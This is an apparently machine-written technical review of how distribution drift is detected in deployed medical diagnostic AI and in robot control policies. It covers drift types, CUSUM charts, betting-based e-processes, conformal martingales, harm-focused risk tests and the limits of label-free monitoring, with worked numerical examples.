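# Monitoring drift in deployed medical AI and learned robot controllers

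## What drift is and what a monitor measures

Drift is a change in the data a deployed machine-learning model receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. Developers normally train a model on past records, test it and freeze its parameters. Hospitals and robot operators may then run it for years while scanners get new software, the mix of patients changes, gripper pads wear smooth and staff alter their routines. Monitoring is needed to find out whether the model's outputs are still good enough.

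Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that scores mammograms for signs of cancer. They used data from 2016 to set the cut-off score above which the system would recommend recalling a woman for further tests. In 2023 they ran the unaltered model silently at two London screening services, with no effect on anyone's care. It recommended recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the cut-off, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

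For the robotic case, *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes a commercial humanoid robot trained to perform a 9.7-minute Japanese festival dance. In recordings from October 2026, the robot finished about 1.5 metres behind where it had started. Three months earlier, the same policy (the learned model that turns sensor readings into movements) had strayed less. Shehata thinks the most likely cause is a change in the calibration of the joints and motion sensors, but has not isolated it, and there were few trials.

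### Three kinds of drift

Write $X$ for a model's input, such as a scan, and $Y$ for the right answer, such as whether the patient has cancer. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ describes how often each combination occurs, and it splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

The standard types of drift differ in which factor changes and which stays constant. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes these types for medicine.

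Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. A hospital might train a model on elderly patients and then use it on younger ones, for whom the same signs still indicate the same diagnosis. Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. In an outbreak, a disease becomes more common, but its symptoms stay much the same. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. If a new guideline lowers the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes, a patient with unchanged test results can go from non-diabetic to diabetic.

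If these definitions did not require $P(X \mid Y)$ to stay the same, nearly every label shift would also count as concept drift. By Bayes' rule, a change in $P(Y)$ alone changes $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, a cough is weaker evidence of a disease when the disease is rare.

Definitions of drift vary. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator. They call label shift "target drift" and extend concept drift to include a change of operating point, in which the manufacturer moves the decision threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. Moving the threshold changes which patients the model flags but not the relation between their scans and their cancers, so it is not drift under the definition by $P(Y \mid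 X)$. A regulator has reason to want the wider definition, since both kinds of change affect patients. The narrower one is more useful for monitoring because the manufacturer already knows when it moved a threshold, while someone has to discover a change in the disease.

Real events usually involve more than one type of drift. A software update to mammography machines tripled the recall rate of an unchanged AI system, a case Rotalinti and colleagues classify as covariate drift. But an update that brightens every image may also change how brightness relates to the underlying tissue, which would change $P(Y \mid X)$ as well. Rotalinti and colleagues also report that Covid-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and changed how likely an infected person was to die. They say that measuring how much each cause contributes to a loss of performance is still an open problem.

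### Drift without damage, and damage that depends on the measure

None of these definitions depends on the model's error. A clinic whose patients become younger has covariate shift even if the model makes fewer errors on younger patients. Drift becomes harmful shift only when it raises the model's error beyond a stated tolerance, which requires deciding which error to count.

For a model that flags patients, sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags and specificity is the share of healthy people it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are ill, which is what a doctor with a flagged patient in front of her wants to know. If $p$ is the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill, then

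$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}.$$

Take a test with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90, and let the prevalence fall from 10% to 2%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged | 180 | 116 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.50 | 0.16 |
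| Classified correctly | 900 | 900 |

This is label shift in its simplest form. The model is the same in both columns and its accuracy stays at 90%, but the share of flagged patients who are ill falls from half to about one in six. An analyst who tracks accuracy would report no problem, and one who tracks the share of patients flagged would see it drop from 18% to 11.6% and might take this for an improvement.

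Two further measures, AUROC and calibration, use the model's scores before anyone applies a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the scores rank the two groups, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect it. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to be ill. A change in prevalence does affect calibration. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It will tend to underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20% do.

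When label shift is the only change, the repair can be as simple as recalibration, which needs no retraining. In the table's example, the odds of illness before any test fall from 10:90 to 2:98, a factor of about 0.18. Converting each predicted risk to odds and multiplying by that factor restores calibration, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes about 16%. The order of the patients does not change, so neither does the AUROC.

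The London data show that one of these measures can worsen sharply while another stays the same. For individual breasts, Kelly and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.98 both in the older data and in the 2023 deployment. The system ranked images as well as before but recommended far too many recalls, and a monitor built on AUROC alone would not have detected the problem. Rotalinti and colleagues similarly point out that covariate drift can leave the ranking of patients intact but change how many of them cross the treatment threshold.

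### The five parts of a monitor

Every drift monitor, from a hospital spreadsheet to an automatic service, has the same five parts. Guan and colleagues write the core of it as

$$\delta(P_{\text{ref}}, P_{\text{cur}}) > \epsilon,$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution in a reference period, $P_{\text{cur}}$ the distribution in a window of recent cases, $\delta$ a statistic that measures how far apart they are, and $\epsilon$ the alarm threshold. The fifth part is the response, meaning what somebody does when the inequality holds. A formula cannot supply that.

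The reference period defines what counts as normal. It may cover the data on which the developers validated the model, or the first months of local use. An old reference can trigger an alarm on the first day, as the 2016 mammograms might have done. If the reference rolls forward every month, the monitor can miss a slow decline because the decline becomes part of the baseline.

The statistic can describe inputs, outputs or results. For inputs, Rotalinti and colleagues list measures such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For outputs, an analyst might follow the share of patients the model flags or the spread of its scores. Results require ground-truth labels, which are the confirmed outcomes used to score predictions. Given these labels, Guan and colleagues would declare degradation when a metric such as accuracy falls more than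 a set margin below its value on the validation data.

Direct tests are the best evidence, but they often come too late. In their main study, which used older mammograms, Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to catch cancers that the original screen had missed. The system's sensitivity was 0.541 with those cancers included and 0.913 with only the cancers that screening had found. A monitor therefore has to use the same definition of the label for both the reference and the window, or a longer follow-up will look like a collapse in performance. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues re-scored the earlier cases with the shorter, three-month definition when they compared them with the 2023 deployment.

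When labels are late or missing, people watch other quantities, called proxy signals. One is the recall rate, which was available within days in London and revealed a problem, but it cannot show whether the extra women recalled had cancer.

A shorter window can reveal drift sooner, but its measurements are noisier. Screening found cancer in 73 of the 9,266 women in the London deployment. At that rate, a window of 1,000 women would contain about eight cancers, so one missed cancer would change the measured sensitivity by about 12 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues saw marked week-to-week swings in both the human and the AI figures, which they describe as an obstacle to detecting drift. A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of evidence for a change, so it doesn't require choosing one fixed window.

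The alarm threshold is separate from the decision threshold. A decision threshold applies to one patient's score and determines whether that patient gets flagged. Lowering it catches more illness but produces more false positives. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a retrospective study across several sites and manufacturers, notes that most thresholds for triaging mammograms are set to balance the two. An alarm threshold applies to a statistic computed over many patients and determines whether somebody investigates the model, so moving it doesn't change any patient's result. Making it more sensitive shortens the detection delay, the time between the start of drift and the alarm, but produces more false alarms.

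When the London team raised its decision threshold, the recall rate at one service dropped by 4.6 percentage points from one period to the next. A monitor that still used the first weeks as its reference could have reported that drop as drift. Any deliberate change to the decision threshold calls for a new reference period, at least for statistics that depend on flags.

The response to drift can range from a closer look to recalibration, retraining or withdrawal. Rotalinti and colleagues would base the choice on the speed, size, cause and impact of the drift. In London the response was a new decision threshold, which the study calls recalibration, though it left the model's scores unchanged.

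### How learned control differs from diagnosis

The most basic difference between a robot policy and a diagnostic model is that a robot's actions change its next input. Misreading one scan does not affect the next patient's scan, but a robot that nudges a cup while reaching for it must then reach for the cup in a new place. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, counts the states that follow from a policy's own mistakes as a source of distribution shift. This also affects testing. An engineer can run last year's scans through a new diagnostic model and compare the answers. *Physical AI* points out that replaying a robot's sensor log cannot establish how a changed policy would have performed, because different actions would have produced different observations. Medicine has a slower version of this loop, in which treatment prevents the outcome that a model predicted.

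Robots also wear out. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes sensor noise that changes with temperature, motors that weaken as the battery drains, and calibration that slips under vibration. It treats the result as persistent covariate shift in what the robot observes. But wear can also change what the robot's actions do. With a worn gripper pad, the same motor command has a different effect on the object, and the three types of drift in diagnosis have no separate term for this change. The remedy may also be mechanical, such as tightening a loose camera mount. *Physical AI* warns that retraining after every deviation risks teaching the policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine.

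How much a given change matters depends on the policy. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes the scene while a robot policy is running, found that a shifted camera hurt one policy most, while sensor noise hurt two others most. For another policy, the overall success rate was 72.6% when the camera moved partway through the task and 72.5% when it didn't. Yet the move turned 66 of the 1,000 cases from success to failure and 67 from failure to success, so an average over all tasks is a poor way to detect such changes.

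Operators may also update the policy while the hardware is changing. *Physical AI* recommends testing the whole compatible configuration as a unit: model weights, controller settings, firmware and each robot's own calibration. It suggests trying a new release on a few robots while others keep running the old one, which helps to separate the effect of the update from other changes at the time. Even then, the fleet's average performance can improve while robots with one version of the gripper get worse. Checking that the model is unchanged has to cover more than its weights. During development, Shehata found that the training software had written wrong settings into the exported file without warning, and the robot trembled and fell even though the neural network in the file was correct.

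Robot operators have the advantage that they often know the outcome of an attempt within minutes, such as whether the robot fell or finished a dance. Some outcomes take more checking, since a gripper can complete its motion without picking anything up, but a camera or a scale can usually confirm the result immediately. Fast labels also make it practical to use a failure monitor, a second model that warns during an attempt that the policy is likely to fail. A single failure can have causes unrelated to drift, so a drift monitor instead looks for change over many attempts.

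Even when outcomes arrive quickly, there can be too few of them to show that a policy has become considerably worse. Shehata had fewer than ten graded trials for each version of the policy. *Physical AI* calculates that even after twenty successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, assuming independent trials and the usual 95% confidence level.

Roboticists also use "drift" in an older sense, to mean a gradual error in position. A walking robot estimates its position from its own motion sensors, and small errors in the estimate add up. Shehata's policy moves the robot to hold its estimated position, so any slow error in the estimate becomes real movement across the floor, and each brief recovery of balance adds a few centimetres. The 1.5 metres that the robot lost in 9.7 minutes are drift in this positional sense. If it lost the same 1.5 metres at every performance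 for a year, there would be no drift in the statistical sense. A monitor should detect the increase over three months, using the distance lost per performance as its statistic and the earlier trials as its reference.

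## Theory: what a drift alarm can and cannot guarantee

A drift monitor can raise an alarm when nothing has changed or miss a change that matters. Statistical methods can cap the rate of false alarms under fairly mild assumptions. Guarantees of detection are weaker because they depend on the size of the shift, the amount of data and whether ground-truth labels are available.

### Two-sample tests and repeated looks

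The simplest drift detector is a two-sample test. An analyst compares a sample from the reference period with a sample of recent cases, and calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both came from the same distribution. If that probability, the p-value, is below 5%, the analyst declares a shift.

For a single quantity, such as a patient's age or the model's score, the analyst can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Images and long patient records have too many dimensions for that. One alternative is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which needs a function $k$, called a kernel, that measures how similar two cases are:

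$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Z,Z')] - 2\,E[k(X,Z)].$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two reference cases, and $Z$ and $Z'$ are two recent ones. If the distributions are the same, cases are on average as similar across the two samples as within them, and the MMD is zero. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list MMD as effective for high-dimensional data if the analyst picks a suitable kernel. They also warn that a test's power, its chance of detecting a real shift, can drop as dimensions are added.

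Both tests work as advertised if the analyst runs them once. But a monitor runs for years. If a hospital runs a 5% test every month for two years and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71,$$

assuming the tests are independent. With weekly tests it exceeds 99%. Tests that share a reference sample are not independent, so the exact figure will differ, but it will usually be far above 5%.

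One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 24 planned tests, each gets about 0.2%. A monitor with no end date needs a division that never runs out, so later tests get very small shares. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider halving the share with each test, which would leave about three in a billion for the 24th, and a slower division that would leave about 0.005%. In their simulations, even the slower division gave much looser bounds than methods designed for continuous use, because it doesn't account for successive tests reusing most of the same data.

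A significant result also shows only that the distributions differ. With enough patients, a two-sample test will detect a shift far too small to affect anyone's care.

### CUSUM and the price of a quiet chart

The CUSUM chart, which dates from 1954, needs two hypotheses: $p_0$, the probability of each result when the model is working normally, and $p_1$, its probability after the drift that the analyst wants to detect. The chart starts at $S_0 = 0$ and follows

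$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right),$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$.

Suppose a diagnostic model normally misses 10% of ill patients, and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 20%. Each time a confirmed case turns out to be a miss, the chart adds $\ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693$. Each time the model caught the illness, it subtracts 0.118, since $\ln(0.80/0.90) = -0.118$. While the miss rate is still 10%, the sum loses 0.037 per case on average, and the floor at zero stops it from sinking. After the rise to 20%, it gains

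$$0.2 \times 0.693 - 0.8 \times 0.118 \approx 0.044$$

per confirmed case. Dividing a limit of 4 by 0.044 gives a delay of about 90 confirmed cases. The true average is somewhat shorter, because the floor cancels some early losses. If 3% of patients are ill, 90 cases means 3,000 patients. In the London mammography deployment, where screening found cancer in about 0.8% of women, it would mean over 11,000. The hospital also has to find the misses, which may take months or years of follow-up.

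Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by the statistician Gary Lorden, which implies that a chart with limit $h$ will run for an average of at least $e^h$ cases before a false alarm.

| Limit | Approximate delay, confirmed cases | Approximate delay, patients (3% ill) | Guaranteed average run before a false alarm, confirmed cases |
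|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68 | 2,300 | at least 20 |
| 4 | 90 | 3,000 | at least 55 |
| 5 | 113 | 3,800 | at least 148 |
| 6 | 135 | 4,500 | at least 403 |

The guarantee is pessimistic, since the average run between false alarms in this example is well over a thousand cases with a limit of 4. Each extra unit on the limit still adds about 23 cases to the delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by roughly 2.7. The longer delay is easier to justify if a false alarm means withdrawing the model than if it only means that somebody checks 20 scans.

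The example also relies on knowing both miss rates. Misses raise the chart's score and hits lower it, but the score rises on average only when the miss rate is above about 14.5%. If the real rate rises from 10% to just 13%, the chart would eventually raise an alarm by chance, but it would detect the change poorly. The risk-adjusted CUSUM charts that hospitals use relax one part of the assumption by giving each patient a different expected risk.

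### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

A CUSUM chart guarantees an average time to a false alarm, but it is certain to raise one if it runs for long enough. Other tests give a stricter guarantee that the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however often anyone checks.

They are based on a bet in which a gambler starts with £1 and stakes money on the model having got worse, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. In the miss-rate example, each miss doubles the gambler's money and each hit multiplies it by 0.889. At a 10% miss rate the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.889 = 1$, so the gambler can't expect to profit. At a 20% miss rate it is 1.11. A large fortune is therefore evidence of drift.

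Ville's inequality, from 1939, puts a number on that evidence. If $M_t$ is the gambler's wealth after $t$ cases, starting from 1, and nothing has changed, then

$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, stopping at £20 would bring in more than £1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. So a monitor that raises an alarm at £20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over its whole life, whether the hospital checks it hourly or once a year.

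Mathematicians call such a wealth process a test martingale if the bets are exactly fair, and a test supermartingale if they may also be unfavourable. An e-process is more general. It is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed, no matter when the analyst stops.

The strict guarantee delays the alarm when drift starts late. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth moves by the same 0.693 and −0.118 as the CUSUM, but without the floor. If the shift is there from the first day, the gambler reaches £20 after about 67 confirmed cases. If it comes after 500 normal cases, the gambler has only about a hundred-millionth of a pound left by then and needs about 480 further cases to reach £20.

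Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, reduce this delay by dividing the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different start date. The gambler who begins just after the shift has lost nothing, but starts with only a small share of the money, which adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. In the miss-rate example, that would be roughly 140 extra cases instead of 413, ignoring smaller terms. Liu and colleagues also prove that no procedure with the same lifetime guarantee can avoid a delay of this order for every possible start date, even if it uses the exact distributions before and after the shift.

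If a hospital expects to run a monitor indefinitely, limiting how often false alarms occur may be enough, and a CUSUM does that without this growing delay. A lifetime guarantee makes more sense where a single false alarm would be very expensive, such as one that stops a production line or takes a device off the market.

### Conformal martingales and the contaminated reference

The gambler in the miss-rate example knew the normal rate. Conformal test martingales work without that knowledge by betting on ranks. Each case gets a score, for instance the model's confidence or the size of its error, and the monitor calculates what share of the cases so far scored lower. This share is the conformal p-value $p_t$. If the order of the cases carries no information, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler can then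 multiply the stake by

$$1 + \eta_t\,(p_t - 0.5),$$

choosing $\eta_t$, between −2 and 2, from earlier p-values. If recent scores have ranked high, a positive $\eta_t$ is a bet that they will continue to do so.

In the standard version, the monitor adds every new case to the pool it ranks the next one against. Suppose the pool starts with 500 cases, and then a scanner update pushes every score above the old range. The first new cases rank near the top, with p-values near 1. After 1,500 new cases, three-quarters of the pool comes from the updated scanner and the average p-value has fallen to about 0.63, so the shift looks more normal the longer it lasts. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. When they introduced a change at step 300 of a simulation, the p-values jumped and then sank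 back towards 0.5. Robot monitors with adaptive alarm thresholds run a similar risk, since a threshold that follows recent data can adjust to the drift it is supposed to detect.

In an extreme case, Podkopaev and Ramdas started a martingale after a harmful shift had already occurred, with no reference data. The martingale did not grow, because the data after the shift were exchangeable with one another. When the martingale started with 100 normal cases, it detected the shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

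The obvious repair, comparing every new case with the same fixed reference set, breaks the false-alarm guarantee if done naively. If the reference cases happen to score a little low, ordinary new cases will rank a little high, and the gambler can keep winning bets on high ranks even though nothing has drifted.

Shaer and colleagues fix this with a tax on each bet. With $\hat p_t$ as the rank against the fixed set, the multiplier becomes

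$$1 + \eta_t(\hat p_t - 0.5) - |\eta_t|\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the reference set and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that it is unrepresentative by more than $\epsilon$. For $n = 500$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.06. A shift that moves the average rank from 0.50 to 0.55 would not normally make the gambler any money. With 2,000 reference cases, $\epsilon$ falls to 0.03 and the same shift becomes detectable. Shaer and colleagues report faster detection than the standard method once the reference set is reasonably large, with more than 500 cases as their example.

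This design also had the late-start problem. Liu and colleagues found that its median detection delay was roughly nine times longer when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases. On synthetic data and corrupted photographs, their own version detected shifts two to five times faster when they came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, dispense with the tax by working out exactly how the ranks depend on one another. A reference set of $n$ cases cuts the range of scores into $n+1$ gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that case $t$ falls into gap $j$ is

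$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier new cases already in that gap. Take nine reference cases, which make ten gaps. Three new cases in a row land in the top one. If the ranks were independent, the probability would be one in 1,000. The correct figure is $\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{2}{11}\times\frac{3}{12}$, or one in 220, since the first case to land there is a hint that the gap is wide. Bets at these odds are exactly fair.

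Kuang and Xia also show that a bet on the average rank gains nothing when scores spread out around the same centre, because high and low ranks cancel. They therefore add a second bet on the distance from the middle and split the money between the two. For a reference set of fixed size, they derive a ceiling on the power of every test that makes no assumption about the underlying distribution, and no betting strategy can exceed it. In their own method, the expected gain from each case shrinks as monitoring goes on. With 500 reference cases, it has halved after about 500 shifted cases.

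All these methods detect a change in the scores, whether or not it is harmful. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) also try to distinguish between the causes of a change. They illustrate this with simulated data and a model that predicts sepsis risk from age alone. One martingale tracks only the inputs. Another also uses the labels, and when the inputs begin to shift, it reweights the reference cases to resemble the current patients.

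If patients become younger and the training data contained plenty of young people, the reweighting adjusts for the change and the monitor raises no alarm. If they become much older than anyone in the training data, the reweighting can't adjust for it, and the monitor raises an alarm. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the martingale that uses labels grows while the one on inputs stays flat, which points to concept drift. The guarantee holds only if the reweighting is accurate. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their theory because it left out a necessary assumption, though they say the practical claims and experiments are unaffected.

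### Tests aimed at harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas ask a more useful question for a hospital: whether the shift is harmful. Let $R_S$ be the model's risk, meaning its average loss, on the reference data, $R_T$ its risk in use and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ the tolerance. The test raises an alarm when it has enough evidence that

$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

The monitor calculates an upper confidence limit for the reference risk $R_S$ once, and updates a lower confidence limit for the current risk $R_T$ as labels arrive. The lower limits form a confidence sequence, which means that they are all correct at once with a stated probability. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit for $R_T$ exceeds the upper limit for $R_S$ plus the tolerance.

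In one simulation, 1,000 reference cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the reference error, and the tolerance for increased error was 5 points. If the observed reference error were 10%, the monitor would raise an alarm only once the lower confidence bound on the current error exceeded 17.5% (10 + 2.5 + 5). A smaller reference set or a wider tolerance raises this threshold, so the monitor takes longer to detect drift.

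The alarm's guarantee requires only that the loss has a fixed maximum, as a simple count of errors does, that the cases are independent, and that somebody supplies labels, which may come late and in batches. The distribution may drift in any way. When Podkopaev and Ramdas tested an image classifier on distorted handwritten digits, the only distortion that consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, which was arguably the mildest to a human eye.

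When the distribution keeps changing, the test's guarantee is about the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 patients, and then 20%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running average doesn't cross 15% until another 1,000 patients have passed. Starting a new test at every case avoids this dilution, but then the guarantee is about the average time to a false alarm, as with CUSUM. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses another detector for harmful changes and finds that the more a shift raises the loss, the shorter the expected delay.

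Podkopaev and Ramdas judge conformal martingales inferior for this task because, in their simulations, a slow benign drift and a slow harmful one produced similar martingales. Prinster and colleagues reply that methods that track risk directly tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly. It is hard to say which is better, since a martingale can react to any departure from normal, while a risk test raises an alarm only once the damage exceeds the tolerance.

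Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet directly on the losses. If $z_i$ is the loss on case $i$, between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ the highest acceptable risk, the wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \epsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. They run one such process for each candidate decision threshold and strike off a threshold when its wealth gets too high. A hospital could see which settings are still acceptable, and an empty list would mean that changing the threshold no longer helps. The method needs a label after each decision. Its false-alarm guarantee also applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a hospital that keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best.

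True labels are the hardest part of all these tests to obtain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels to correct many guessed ones. Suppose a second model guesses labels for 1,000 new cases, and the deployed model disagrees with those guesses on 8% of them. On 100 other cases with both kinds of label, the deployed model's error rate is 7% by the guessed labels and 12% by the true ones. The corrected estimate is $8 + (12 - 7) = 13\%$. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the guesses are, because bad guesses only add noise. But the cases with true labels must be a random sample, which a hospital does not have if it confirms diagnoses mostly in patients the model flagged.

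*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that needs no new labels. It uses an error estimator, a second model trained to predict where the first will go wrong, and a cut-off that separates likely large errors from small ones. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the share of cases the estimator wrongly marks as large errors does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but a hospital without labels can't check whether it holds for its own patients.

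On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the method had a power of 0.83, meaning it detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, only about 2% of its alarms were false, but its power fell to 0.48. Substituting estimated errors directly into the Podkopaev–Ramdas test gave a power of only 0.01 on the same census data.

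*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead describes a method that looks for growing disagreement among plausible models. The method's guarantees also depend on assumptions, and its detection rate varied more between runs than those of other methods.

### Why concept drift can be undetectable without labels

No label-free method can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The proof needs no advanced mathematics.

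Suppose two hospitals use the same frozen model, and their patients and test results follow the same distribution. Nothing has changed at hospital A, but the definition of diabetes has changed at hospital B. $P(Y \mid X)$ therefore differs between the hospitals even though $P(X)$ is the same.

A monitor without labels has only the inputs and whatever it can calculate from them. That includes the model's scores, its confidence, the share of patients it flags, its estimated errors and its disagreement with other frozen models. Any sequence of inputs is as likely in B as in A, so every one of these quantities has the same distribution in both hospitals. The alarm therefore does too:

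$$P_B(\text{alarm}) = P_A(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha.$$

Every alarm in A is false. If the monitor keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%, its chance of detecting the drift in B is also below 5%. This limit holds for any number of patients and any algorithm.

Experimental results match the theorem. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept drift in two domains, and none of its proxy signals changed in any time window.

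A change in the inputs doesn't show whether a model's performance has changed, either. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have an infection, and 80% of them cough, as do 20% of the other patients. Then 26% of all patients cough, and 31% of those who cough are infected. Now suppose the share who cough rises to 38%. If an outbreak is the cause and the infected and uninfected are each as likely to cough as before, 30% of patients are now infected, including 63% of those who cough. If the clinic is instead seeing more people with a cough, and a cough is as likely as before to mean infection, 31% of those who cough are still infected. A model that flags everyone with a cough is about twice as precise in the outbreak, although it receives the same inputs in both cases.

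Garg and colleagues generalize this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Without restrictions on the classifier, an analyst can determine its accuracy on new, unlabelled data only if the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the new $P(Y \mid X)$. Assuming pure covariate shift meets this condition, because $P(Y \mid X)$ then stays the same by definition. But no method works for every kind of shift, so every label-free accuracy estimate relies on an assumption about what changed.

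Overcoming this limit requires information that doesn't come from the inputs. A small random sample of confirmed diagnoses would be enough. A rise in how often doctors overrule the model might also be enough, provided the doctors have noticed the change themselves. For a robot, the next camera image often provides this information.

### Should medicine demand guarantees?

Dolin and colleagues argue that deployed medical AI should be monitored with formal tests. They describe the usual practice as manual and sporadic, and say clinicians often discover a decline only after it has harmed patients. A formal test has to state in advance what counts as unacceptable deterioration and how often false alarms may occur. Other teams can repeat it and regulators can audit it. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a shift in the data, then for a loss of performance, and then checking which groups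 of patients are affected, because an average can hide a decline within a group.

Some researchers prefer two-sample tests to conformal martingales, partly because exchangeability is easily violated in healthcare. Patients seen at the same site or in the same period resemble one another, and treatment creates further dependence. These researchers also object that conformal methods can't tell covariate shift from concept drift. That is true of the standard version, but WATCH was designed to distinguish them, although it needs labels to do so.

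The objection about dependence also applies to Dolin and colleagues' own proposal, which assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed within each window. They acknowledge that the framework still needs to be extended to dependent data. Dependence can raise the false alarm rate substantially. Suppose each window holds 1,000 patients, seen over 20 days at 50 a day, and the outcomes of patients seen on the same day have a correlation of just 0.05. By the standard formula for clustered data, the variance of the average is $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$ times as large as for independent patients. The 1,000 patients therefore carry as much information as 290 independent ones, and a nominal 5% test comparing the averages of two windows would raise a false alarm about 29% of the time.

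An analyst can reduce this error by treating the day rather than the patient as the unit, or by using a test that allows for dependence, such as the betting test of Timans and colleagues. That test's guarantee requires only that the expected loss on each case, given everything seen before, stays at or below the limit. But a limit on each case is very strict. If the scanner performs badly every Monday and recovers on Tuesday, the model breaches the limit every week, and an alarm is formally correct even if the model's average loss over the year is acceptable. The hospital still has to decide whether a bad Monday justifies intervening.

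## Experiments on medical data

To test a drift detector, researchers need data with a known change. Some use a historical event, such as the arrival of Covid-19. Others take recorded cases and alter the mix themselves, for instance by adding scans from young patients. They can then measure how large a shift and how many cases the detector needs before it raises an alarm.

### Chest X-rays and the arrival of Covid-19

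*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network checked each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. When the COVID-19 pandemic arrived in March 2020, previously uncommon hazy patches in both lungs became frequent in the images, and fewer people came in with other illnesses.

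The team tracked the network's AUROC and ran three detectors that need no labels. The first turned each X-ray into 512 numbers using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and can rebuild the image from it. The second used the diagnostic network's 14 outputs, and the third combined both. Each detector compared recent images with older ones using an MMD test. In the pandemic experiment, the team drew 500 images from each of two periods, normally 30 days long and 30 days apart.

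The AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed during the first wave of Covid-19. The combined detector picked up both the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

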